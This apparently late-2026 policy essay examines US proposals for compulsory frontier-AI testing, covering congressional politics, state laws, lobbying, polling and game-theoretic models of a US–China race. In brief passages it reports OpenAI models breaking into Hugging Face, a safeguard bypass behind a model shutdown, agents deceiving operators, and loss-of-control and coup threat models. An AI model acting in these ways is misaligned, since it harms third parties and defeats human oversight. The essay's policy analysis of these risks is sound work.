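As late as March 2026, a White House framework for Congress opposed creating any new federal body to write AI rules. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, praised it for leaving AI to existing agencies, arguing that a model that reads medical scans raises different questions from one that writes social media posts. That is a good argument against one regulator for every use of AI, but a weaker one against testing frontier models, because a single model can do both jobs, and a medical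 regulator wouldn't check whether it could also hack a bank.

Anthropic's Mythos model prompted White House officials to draft an order on testing, according to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026). The draft invited developers to give the government access to a model for 90 days before its public launch. Trump planned to sign it on 21 May but cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand, reportedly after calls from his former AI czar David Sacks and other technology leaders.

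Sacks, Elon Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly opposed the order, while OpenAI reportedly supported it (Washington Times, 2026). Companies worried that 90 days would delay their products or stop them from sharing models with allied countries that run their own tests. Trump said the order "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China. The reports don't prove that the calls were decisive, but the version he signed 12 days later cut the 90 days to 30.

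Trump's position has kept changing since then. In June his Commerce Department forced Anthropic's best models offline. In September he called the warnings about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Two weeks later he signed the voluntary safety accord with six companies.

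Disagreement among Trump's advisers explains some of this. Kevin Hassett talked about FDA-style approval and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about the banks, while Sacks wanted the companies to take responsibility themselves. Trump also seems to object less to government power over AI than to rules about how he uses that power. In the same September post, he boasted that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over these companies.

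### Divisions in both parties

In September, Speaker Mike Johnson gave the simplest Republican case against a law. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he said of the companies, adding that the country would lose its edge over China if it imposed a moratorium on AI development. A testing law isn't a moratorium, but opponents often treat them as the same.

Other Republicans accept some federal role. John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, and Ted Cruz, who chairs its Commerce Committee, spent months negotiating a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Cruz said he would like "independent judges" to play a part in AI safety. Josh Hawley wants the Energy Department to run compulsory tests. He told reporters that the administration was already doing some of this informally and that he wanted "a little more process around it". His argument may be the easiest for other Republicans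 to accept, because it presents a law as formalizing something Trump already does.

Even small measures have had trouble passing. In September the Senate blocked a bill by Louisiana Republican John Kennedy to make developers install an emergency shutdown control (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*).

Of the Democrats likely to run a committee, Maria Cantwell has the most detailed plan. Under her October framework, NIST would set standards for frontier models, and government and private testers would check the models continuously. An aide quoted in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) suggested that national-security experts should test whether models can help with biological weapons, while outside groups could test whether agents deceive their operators. Cantwell has not yet decided how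 the government would enforce the standards.

The contest to lead the new Senate majority has made the issue more prominent. On 19 November, John Hickenlooper wrote to both candidates, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, asking for a "day-one plan" on AI. In the letter, he supported outside evaluation and suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). Van Hollen replied within days with a plan to require independent evaluation of the leading companies, described in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026).

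Democrats don't agree on how far to go, though. Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with them, wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation*, an opinion article from the office of Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, warns that slowing down would let China write the rules. Liccardo would put more effort into training workers and dealing with rising utility bills.

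### What the companies say and what they pay for

Anthropic and OpenAI both want compulsory testing, though only Anthropic would let the government block a model. Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that frontier developers use, joined Google and Meta in signing the September accord. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the White House that "safety is how trust is earned", Basu reports. A company risks very little by saying this about a one-page accord that no regulator enforces.

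The companies and their leaders fund political goals that differ somewhat from their public positions. The largest AI political network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are among its biggest donors, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Brockman's donations are personal, but they help a network whose aims are much closer to Sacks's than to OpenAI's published proposal for compulsory tests.

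Anthropic's spending fits its public position better. It is a major backer of Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million, and that the company gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that the money not go to elections.

AI political committees spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, Stan reports. That is nearly eight times what Congress gives the testing center in a year. Companies also lobby directly: Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic reported about $3 million each. These totals cover every subject the companies lobby on, so we can't tell from them how much went to lobbying for or against testing.

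The AI groups' election spending achieved surprisingly little. In June, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to defeat Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary for Congress. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Two groups linked to Leading the Future then spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline", but she lost.

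Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. That reading is generous, because Republicans lost almost everywhere that year, including most of those backed by either network. Still, the results suggest that AI money can't easily protect a politician from angry voters, which should make wavering members of Congress less afraid of that money.

### The fight over state laws

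California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and notify the state of a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from using models internally. The law protects employees who report dangers. A violation of the law can cost up to $1 million.

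New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's approach, but it requires incident reports within 72 hours and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations. Neither state makes a company submit its model to government testers or wait for permission to release it.

Companies could therefore obey both laws without much difficulty. They worry more that dozens of states will pass stricter laws that differ from each other, so that a developer has to build for the strictest law. R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) argues that states shouldn't regulate frontier models beyond their borders, because doing so affects trade between states and could weaken American companies against Chinese ones. Google and OpenAI also asked the White House in 2025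 for relief from state rules.

State legislators object that Congress has offered little in return. In *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues point to deepfakes, job losses and the exploitation of vulnerable consumers, none of which a frontier testing law would address. Labor groups, which also want limits on how employers use AI, opposed the June draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, the Washington Examiner reports. Industry and civil-society groups opposed it too.

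Congress has already refused to override state AI laws without offering a federal policy in return. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Republicans then tried to put preemption into the annual defense bill. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* concluded that any new attempt would need to include substantive federal AI policy to have a realistic chance of passing.

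That bargain shaped the early 2026 bills, which offered federal safety rules in exchange for preemption. The late-2026 bills drop preemption. It had made Trahan's bill unpopular with some Democrats and safety advocates, and after the election Democrats no longer needed to offer it to get a bill through a Republican committee.

But Cruz wants any federal standard to deal with what he calls the "patchwork" of state laws, so preemption is still the most valuable thing Democrats can offer Republicans. In a sensible trade, federal law would override only state rules on catastrophic risks from frontier models, and only once federal testing had begun. States could keep their laws on children, employment and deepfakes.

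### What voters want

A Quinnipiac poll reported in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) found that 91% of Americans think the country should establish safety guardrails for AI systems, and 74% don't trust the leaders of AI companies. But "guardrails" could mean almost anything, and the question didn't include any tradeoffs.

In April and May 2025, Gallup asked about 3,100 adults a harder question, and 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Only 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. About seven in ten wanted independent experts to run safety tests. This survey is better evidence of support for testing, but it is more than a year old, and Gallup didn't ask about a power to block releases.

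In the November 2026 exit poll, more than half of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, as Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) note in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*. Because the question combined the two subjects, and Stan reports that voters also rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, many of them may have been thinking about electricity bills rather than risks such as bioweapons. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, says 81% in its pre-election poll wanted candidates who support AI safety, but few people would tell a pollster that they oppose safety.

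Public opinion gives politicians a good reason to pass something called an AI safety law, but much less guidance about whether that law should include government testers.

### Capture, big companies and political favorites

Some opponents see no need for a testing authority. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Free to Prosper* attributes much of the current debate to fear of "highly speculative risks". That view was easier to defend before the Hugging Face break-in, though a catastrophe is still hypothetical. Other objections would apply even if the risks were real.

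An industry can gain control of its own regulator, which economists call regulatory capture. George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is the normal result of regulation. A testing authority would be especially vulnerable, since it would oversee five or six companies and hire many of its experts from them. Congress could make testers wait before taking a job with a company they had tested, but that would deter some good candidates. A better protection is to publish findings and the reasons for each decision. The companies already have influence without a regulator, as the calls before 21 May suggest, and that influence is much harder for outsiders to see.

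Critics also worry that testing would protect the largest developers from competition. In 2025, Thierer, of the R Street Institute, repeated to a House committee the warning that "paperwork favors the powerful". The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and fares from 1938 to 1978, is a bad precedent because it never let a new major airline into the market. But the board's job included limiting competition, whereas a safety tester would have no reason to consider whether the country needs another AI company.

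Congress can also exempt small developers. If testing cost a company $5 million a year, and the law applied only above $500 million in revenue, testing would cost at most 1% of revenue. The exemption wouldn't help a company just below the threshold that wanted to grow. The big companies also don't all act as if testing would clearly benefit them. Anthropic wants it, but Zuckerberg reportedly opposed even the voluntary version.

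Political misuse is the hardest objection to answer. An administration could delay a critic's model or approve a donor's without proper testing. This is a particular problem for Democrats, whose main bills would give the Department of Commerce, and in two cases the secretary personally, power to block AI models. On 23 November Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, promised to investigate Nvidia and "corrupt abuse of power by Howard Lutnick and the Department of Commerce" (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*).

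Their best reply is that Lutnick has already used such a power, without published standards or an ordinary way to appeal. Trahan argues that her bill would put responsibility for AI safety "out in the open" instead of inside the security agencies. Openness alone wouldn't stop a determined president, but Congress could let the secretary block a model only after the testing staff had reported a specific danger in writing, and could require a judge to review the order within days. An official who wanted to punish a company would then need career scientists to invent a test result. This would work only if the president couldn't easily replace those scientists, and the White House has already removed one director of the center.

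### The votes

By mid-November Democrats had won 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169, and 55 Senate seats to 44, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Ten House seats and one Senate seat were still undecided. The table shows how many Republican votes a bill would need if every member voted and every Democrat supported it.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
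|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 256–266 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 55–56 | 4–5 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 256–266 | 24–34 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 55–56 | 11–12 |

Senate Democrats could abolish the 60-vote rule with a simple majority, but Trump could still veto the bill. *The new battle for Congress* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he posted a picture of a red "VETO" hat after the election. He has since called himself "Veto Corleone" but also signaled that he was willing to work with Democrats, according to Reed (2026) in *Trump dubs himself ‘Veto Corleone’ as Democrats prepare to take power*. He could also avoid either endorsing or fighting a bill by leaving it unsigned for ten days while Congress is in session, after which it would become law.

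Democrats also have to agree on who writes the bill. Cantwell would probably chair the Commerce Committee, but she stayed out of the talks between Cruz and Klobuchar and objected to a light-touch approach. Those talks had stalled by late September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Hickenlooper proposes a select committee on AI, while Van Hollen prefers a joint committee with the House. Either could hold useful hearings, but a new committee might spend months arguing with the existing ones about its powers. Hickok and Rotenberg want public hearings because Schumer held much of the Senate's AI work behind closed doors in 2023, which they think wasted an opportunity.

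A shorter route is to attach testing rules to a bill that Congress has to pass, usually the annual defense bill. In 2026 senators tried to use it to pass an AI antitrust exemption, Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Trump would have to veto the whole defense bill to stop an AI provision in it. He vetoed one in December 2020 over other issues, and Congress overrode him. But the defense committees often drop a provision if the committee responsible for the subject objects, so Cantwell and Cruz would probably still have to agree. Annual spending bills could raise the testing center's budget without giving it any new powers.

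Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the threat of a veto to push Democrats towards lighter rules, which he welcomes. He is probably right that it will. The easiest law to pass would make the center permanent, pay for more staff and require incident reports. Compulsory testing might follow if Republicans got limited preemption in return. A blocking power would be harder to pass. Trump has one reason to accept it, since it would give his own department's shutdown power a much firmer legal basis, but Democrats would have to decide whether they trusted him with it.

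## How does the argument from the race work, and is it sound?

According to the race argument, a country that makes its AI developers wait for safety tests will lose to a country that doesn't. The argument is sound if a rival is close behind, won't wait under any circumstances, and could turn the delay into a lasting advantage. It is much weaker against short tests, which may take less time than the leader has to spare. It mostly fails for competition between American companies, because one law would bind them all.

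### The argument in four steps

On 13 September 2026 a reporter asked President Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to stay ahead "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). A day earlier Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had agreed.

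Trump's answer leaves out several steps. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Testing slows down the country that requires it.
2. A rival is close enough behind to take the lead.
3. Whoever gets there first gains a decisive, or at least a lasting, advantage.
4. The rival's victory would be worse than anything a less tested American model is likely to do.

If all four are true, the United States should not make its developers wait. But people who talk about the race often accept only some of them. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said "America has to beat China in the AI race" and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China", according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). At the same hearing, Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Cantwell has since proposed continuous testing of frontier models,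 so she evidently thinks the country can test and still win. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted AI labs held accountable for what they create but said it was important to stay ahead of China, according to Qi's article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026).

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives the boldest version of the third premise. He wrote in 2024 that superintelligence "will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Katzke and Futerman (2024) quote him in *The Manhattan Trap* as an example of the view they want to refute. That same year, a congressional commission on China recommended trying to reach AGI first through a program modeled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

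### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the race mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works properly with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

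A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins. At e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, which is the fourth premise in an extreme form.

Suppose an American team has a capability of 0.8, a Chinese team has 0.5, both know these numbers, and enmity is 1. If the American team chooses a safety level of 0.5, it scores 0.3. The Chinese team can then win by choosing 0.19 and scoring 0.31. Its AI would have only a 19% chance of working, but it gains nothing from an American success, so it takes the risk. The American team therefore has to cut its safety to 0.3, which raises its score to 0.5. The Chinese team can't beat that even with no precautions, so the Americans win, with a 70% chance of disaster.

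In general, the leader can maintain a safety level equal to the capability gap divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

| Gap in capability | Enmity | Safety the leader can afford | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |

With the gap at 0.3 and enmity at 1, a law that binds only the American team changes nothing if it requires a safety level of 0.3, because the team could be that safe and still win. If it requires 0.6, the Chinese team wins with a safety level just under 0.3. The race argument is most convincing in this second case, because the chance of disaster is still about 70% and the Americans have also lost.

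A law that demands complete safety lowers the American score to −0.2, so the Chinese team can win with a safety level just under 0.7. This makes people everywhere safer, because the chance of disaster drops from 70% to about 30%, but an American government with an enmity of 1 would still count it as a total defeat.

If the law binds both teams, each has to choose a safety level of 1. Their scores are then −0.2 and −0.5, so the Americans still win, and there is no disaster.

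### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average danger before anyone knows how the capabilities will turn out. If no team knows any capability, even its own, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en) for n teams, or zero once μ is at least en. If every team knows every capability, it is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) as long as μ is no greater than e, with a longer formula for larger values. Setting μ at 1 gives these results:

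| What the teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in all of these cases, and less enmity makes it safer. Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know how they compare with their rivals, because a leader who knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut precautions. A testing authority that published scores for unreleased models could therefore make the race worse. Publishing scores for released models matters much less, since companies advertise their own scores and anyone can buy access and run tests.

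The risk of disaster also falls when capability matters more than corner-cutting in deciding who wins. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and full information, raising μ (the importance of capability relative to corner-cutting) from 1 to 5 cuts the risk from 67% to 19%. If chips and talent mostly decide who leads in AI, a developer gains very little by skipping a month of tests.

None of these percentages is a forecast. The race model assumes a single finish line, which AGI lacks, and lets each team make only one choice. It also assumes that every precaution slows a team down, though some can be taken alongside other work. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster hurts all the teams equally. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, much of the harm fell on Hugging Face, which wasn't in the race. A developer that expects outsiders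 to bear the damage has even less reason to be careful than the race model implies.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

Whether one side should hold back depends on whether the rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. In a stag hunt, named for hunters who can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts, each side prefers to hold back if the other will, and races only if it expects the other to race. Katzke and Futerman call this a "trust dilemma" and think it describes a race to superintelligence.

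The table shows the payoffs to the United States, using their numbers for the stag hunt. (Their own table prints the two mixed outcomes the other way round, which would contradict their definition.)

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The US holds back | 10 | 0 |
| The US races | 2 in a stag hunt, 12 in a prisoner's dilemma | 1 |

Let p be the chance that China holds back. In the stag hunt, restraint is worth 10p to the United States on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so restraint is better whenever p is above 1/9 (about 11%). This is why Katzke and Futerman believe an agreement could work even if inspections were far from perfect. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better whatever the value of p, and a country that holds back alone lets its rival win.

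The result depends heavily on the value assigned to being the sole winner. Katzke and Futerman set it at 2 because they think the winner would probably face war, lose control of its AI or lose its democracy. A government that expects to win and stay in control might set it at 9. It would then hold back only if it were more than 50% sure that China would too. At 10 or above, it would never hold back.

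Trust is also scarce. According to Qi, Chinese experts told the Global Times that Amodei's call for a slowdown and the administration's refusal were both meant to contain China. If officials in Beijing agree, American restraint will reassure them less than it should.

But both games are about whether to build superintelligence at all, and a month of testing is a much smaller commitment. Testing also benefits the United States whatever China does, because it finds flaws in models that American banks and hospitals are about to use. So the United States could sensibly decide to test its models even if China doesn't, while still refusing to be the only country that stops development.

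### The best case for racing

Katzke and Futerman oppose racing but give one of the clearest examples in its favor. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and estimates a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it estimates a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead. It considers that just as bad as losing control of its own system, whether or not China keeps control. A government that cares most about national survival will go ahead because that is the smaller risk.

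The example works differently for testing. Suppose further tests would cut the American risk from 10% to 5%, but the delay would raise China's chance of reaching AGI first. The tests would still be worthwhile if that increase was below about five percentage points. An opponent of a 30-day review therefore has to argue that 30 days would raise China's chance by more than that, which is plausible if the American lead is a few weeks but hard to believe if it is a year.

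*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a bleaker case. In its model, even the fear of a huge catastrophe doesn't restrain a race if the winner gains enough over whoever comes second. For example, if two countries' AIs would carry the same 30% chance of catastrophe and one of the countries is certain to deploy, holding back doesn't avoid the risk. It only affects who benefits if things go well, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the decision. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes Washington and Beijing as already in this "suicide region", where each knows the technology is unsafe but is more afraid of the other getting it first.

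The reasoning is valid, but the conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that somebody will certainly deploy. That assumption can also become true because people believe it. Several contributors to a Cambridge collection of essays make the same point about the whole idea of an AI arms race, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. Other models have more hopeful results. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

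Even if one side will certainly deploy, the American model doesn't have to be as risky as its rival. If tests cut the risk from the American model from 30% to 10%, the best outcome is for that model to be both first and tested. The pre-emption argument then supports making tests fast, with enough staff to avoid a queue, much more than it supports skipping them.

### Does testing slow the leader?

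A rule requiring tests before public release delays sales more than research. While testers examine a finished model, its developer can keep training the next one, so making customers wait a month might not delay AGI by a month. The rule could still slow research indirectly, because sales pay for it. But the companies are raising huge sums from investors, and losing a month's revenue from one model is unlikely to stop them building.

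The race argument is a stronger objection to tests before internal use, which the draft SAFE AI Act would require, than to tests before release. Developers use their best models to write code and run experiments, so withholding a new model from them for a month would slow their research. But testing before internal use also offers more protection, because some of the danger comes before release.

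Skipping checks can also cause delays, as Boeing found when regulators grounded the 737 MAX. Anthropic's Fable 5 was offline for nearly three weeks. An agreed test before launch might have shortened that outage, though earlier testing had missed the bypass that led to the shutdown.

### Is China running the same race?

American fears of losing to China grew sharply in 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Technology companies soon began using those fears to argue against regulation, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Mark Zuckerberg did so in 2018, when he testified to the Senate about the misuse of Facebook users' data.

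Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, has criticized talk of an AI race for years. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), he and Stephen Cave warned that a race, or even talk of one, could encourage people to cut corners. He titled a later chapter on the subject "The most dangerous fiction". A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls the story of a US–China race for global dominance "a fiction" that people in the West, many of whom profit from it, promote far more than people in China do.

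Calling the race a "fiction" goes too far in 2026. President Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI was a "strategic technology" and urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software. He also warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges", so speed doesn't seem to be his only goal. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that Chinese developers are competing on other kinds of progress, partly because of constraints on their industry and partly because of Beijing's priorities. China can be a serious competitor without sprinting to AGI. How close it is has to be measured, and an executive who profits from the race story may still be right about it.

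*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that Western observers have overestimated Chinese progress in AI before, and that a false belief in a close race could push leaders into catastrophic risks. American scientists began work on the atomic bomb partly because they feared a German one. By late 1944 Allied investigators had learned that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the American project continued, and some of the scientists later regretted their part in it. The paper recommends a serious intelligence effort to find out how far China has got, for instance by tracking its data centers' power use and the number of chips smuggled in.

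*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that the racing view implies slowing your rival's developers as well as not slowing your own. A government that believes in the race could therefore also protect its lead by limiting sales of advanced chips to China. In the model above, a wider gap lets the leader take more safety precautions without losing the lead, so chip controls that worked would allow more time for testing.

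### Would the winner keep an advantage?

Katzke and Futerman set two conditions for a decisive military advantage. The new AI would have to increase a country's power very suddenly, because rivals could keep up with gradual gains. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, perhaps by finding or disabling an enemy's missiles. Otherwise, even a much weaker country could threaten to destroy American cities.

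History gives the idea limited support. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but that didn't let it dictate to the Soviet Union, which caught up with help from its spies. Superintelligence could be different if it sped up its own improvement, so that a lead of a few months kept growing, but nobody knows whether that would happen.

A rival that expected to lose such a race might try to stop the leader. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that countries would sabotage a bid for AI dominance, at first with cyberattacks on training runs and eventually with strikes on data centers. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction". Others doubt that it would be stable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites David Abecassis of MIRI, who set out changes the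 plan would need before it could deter anyone. The 2026 paper also warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give a more practical reason to doubt that a short lead is worth much. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organizations will change more slowly, and that this will limit how fast AI's effects are felt. For example, AI might speed up drug discovery, but patients would still wait years for clinical trials. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed economies gradually. If they are right, the country that puts AI to use best will gain more than the one that gets a model a month sooner, and evidence that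 a model is safe might help hospitals and banks adopt it.

This argument is persuasive for the economy but less so for hacking. An intelligence agency doesn't have to reorganize itself to use a model that breaks into computers, so a few months' lead in hacking could be valuable without being decisive. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* rejects the idea of total victory for either country, which is consistent with temporary advantages like this one.

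People who use the race to argue against testing face a dilemma. If the first superintelligence would overpower every army on earth, losing control of it would be a catastrophe for its maker too, so careful testing would be very valuable. If AI is a powerful but ordinary technology, a failure would do less harm, but so would a month's delay.

### Is a Chinese victory worse than an American mistake?

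The fourth premise compares two outcomes that nobody has seen. Most Americans would presumably accept a limited accident, such as a model leaking its customers' data, to avoid Chinese military dominance. Loss of control over a superintelligence is much harder to accept for that purpose, because it would matter little which country had built it.

Some people have thought that no victory is worth such a risk. The physicist Arthur Compton, recalling fears that the first atomic test might burn up the atmosphere, said it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than risk ending humanity. Katzke and Futerman call this an extreme position and don't rely on it. Their stronger point is that the sudden leap in AI required by the third premise would also make AI hardest to control. Methods that worked on one model might fail on a vastly stronger one, and researchers would have little time to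 find new methods.

They also question whether an American victory would protect democracy. A company, a project leader or a few security officials who controlled such a system would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans that the country would have over China, and could use it to stage a coup. Today's models are far from posing that danger, but it is a reason for outsiders to learn what the most powerful systems can do before a few people control them. A testing authority with access to internal models could help with that.

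Rushing could even help China directly. If a developer neglects security and spies steal the model's parameters, China gets years of American work at very little cost. Any testing law meant to withstand the race argument should therefore include checks on how well companies protect their models.

### The race between American companies

According to the passage that calls the US–China race a fiction, the real race to AGI is among companies that are mostly American. The four premises fit these companies well. Anthropic might worry that a month of tests would let OpenAI overtake it, that the leader would keep the best customers and researchers, and that OpenAI would be less careful. OpenAI could think the same about Anthropic. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a race among five such companies is more dangerous than a race between two.

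The heads of several leading developers have come close to admitting that they are stuck in the race. Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported a coordinated slowdown for safety, while Trump and his allies dismissed their worries as overblown or self-serving. Their support may be partly self-interested, since a slowdown suits whoever is ahead. But it is also what you would expect in a stag hunt, where each player would hold back if they could trust the others to do so.

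A voluntary promise is a weak basis for that trust because any company could quietly break it. An agreement among competitors to slow down might also violate antitrust law. Congress can solve both problems by requiring every frontier developer to undergo the same tests and sending inspectors to check. The companies would then finish in the same order with less risk, as in the example where the law bound both teams. The tests would have to be equally quick for everyone, or the companies would start competing to be tested first.

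American law can't delay Chinese labs, so this removes only part of the problem. But it means an opponent of testing has to show that the whole American industry, set back by the same few weeks, would fall behind China, and not just that Anthropic would fall behind OpenAI.

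## How much ground would testing cost the United States?

The United States would probably lose little of its lead over China by testing each frontier model for 30 days before public release, because developers could keep working during the tests. Most estimates from 2026 put Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. The United States would lose much more of that lead if reviews had no deadline, or if companies had to wait before using their own new models for research.

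### How far behind is China?

Researchers usually estimate the US lead by testing a new Chinese model and finding out when American models first did equally well. CAISI, the US government's testing center, did this in April 2026 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, then DeepSeek's newest model, and three months later with GLM-5.2, made by the Beijing company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before it.

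The center combines results from many tests using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together. On the center's scale, a model 400 points ahead of another has ten times the odds of solving a task. If the weaker model has an even chance, the stronger one should succeed about 91% of the time.

Other groups compare open-weight models with closed ones, which only the developer can run. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so these comparisons give a rough idea of China's position, though Chinese companies may have better models they haven't published. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, compares the two on hacking. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has a general capability index and a separate one for hacking, which Barry uses in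 *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Measured by | Models | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | About 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Best open-weight models | Overall | 4 on average |
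| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 |

### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the disagreement is about which American models to count. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but gave it only to selected partners. Epoch AI found that its hacking ability was about seven months ahead of the trend. Zvi Mowshowitz says in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model* that there is a case for a lag of four to seven months, but only if you go by public release dates and ignore models like Mythos.

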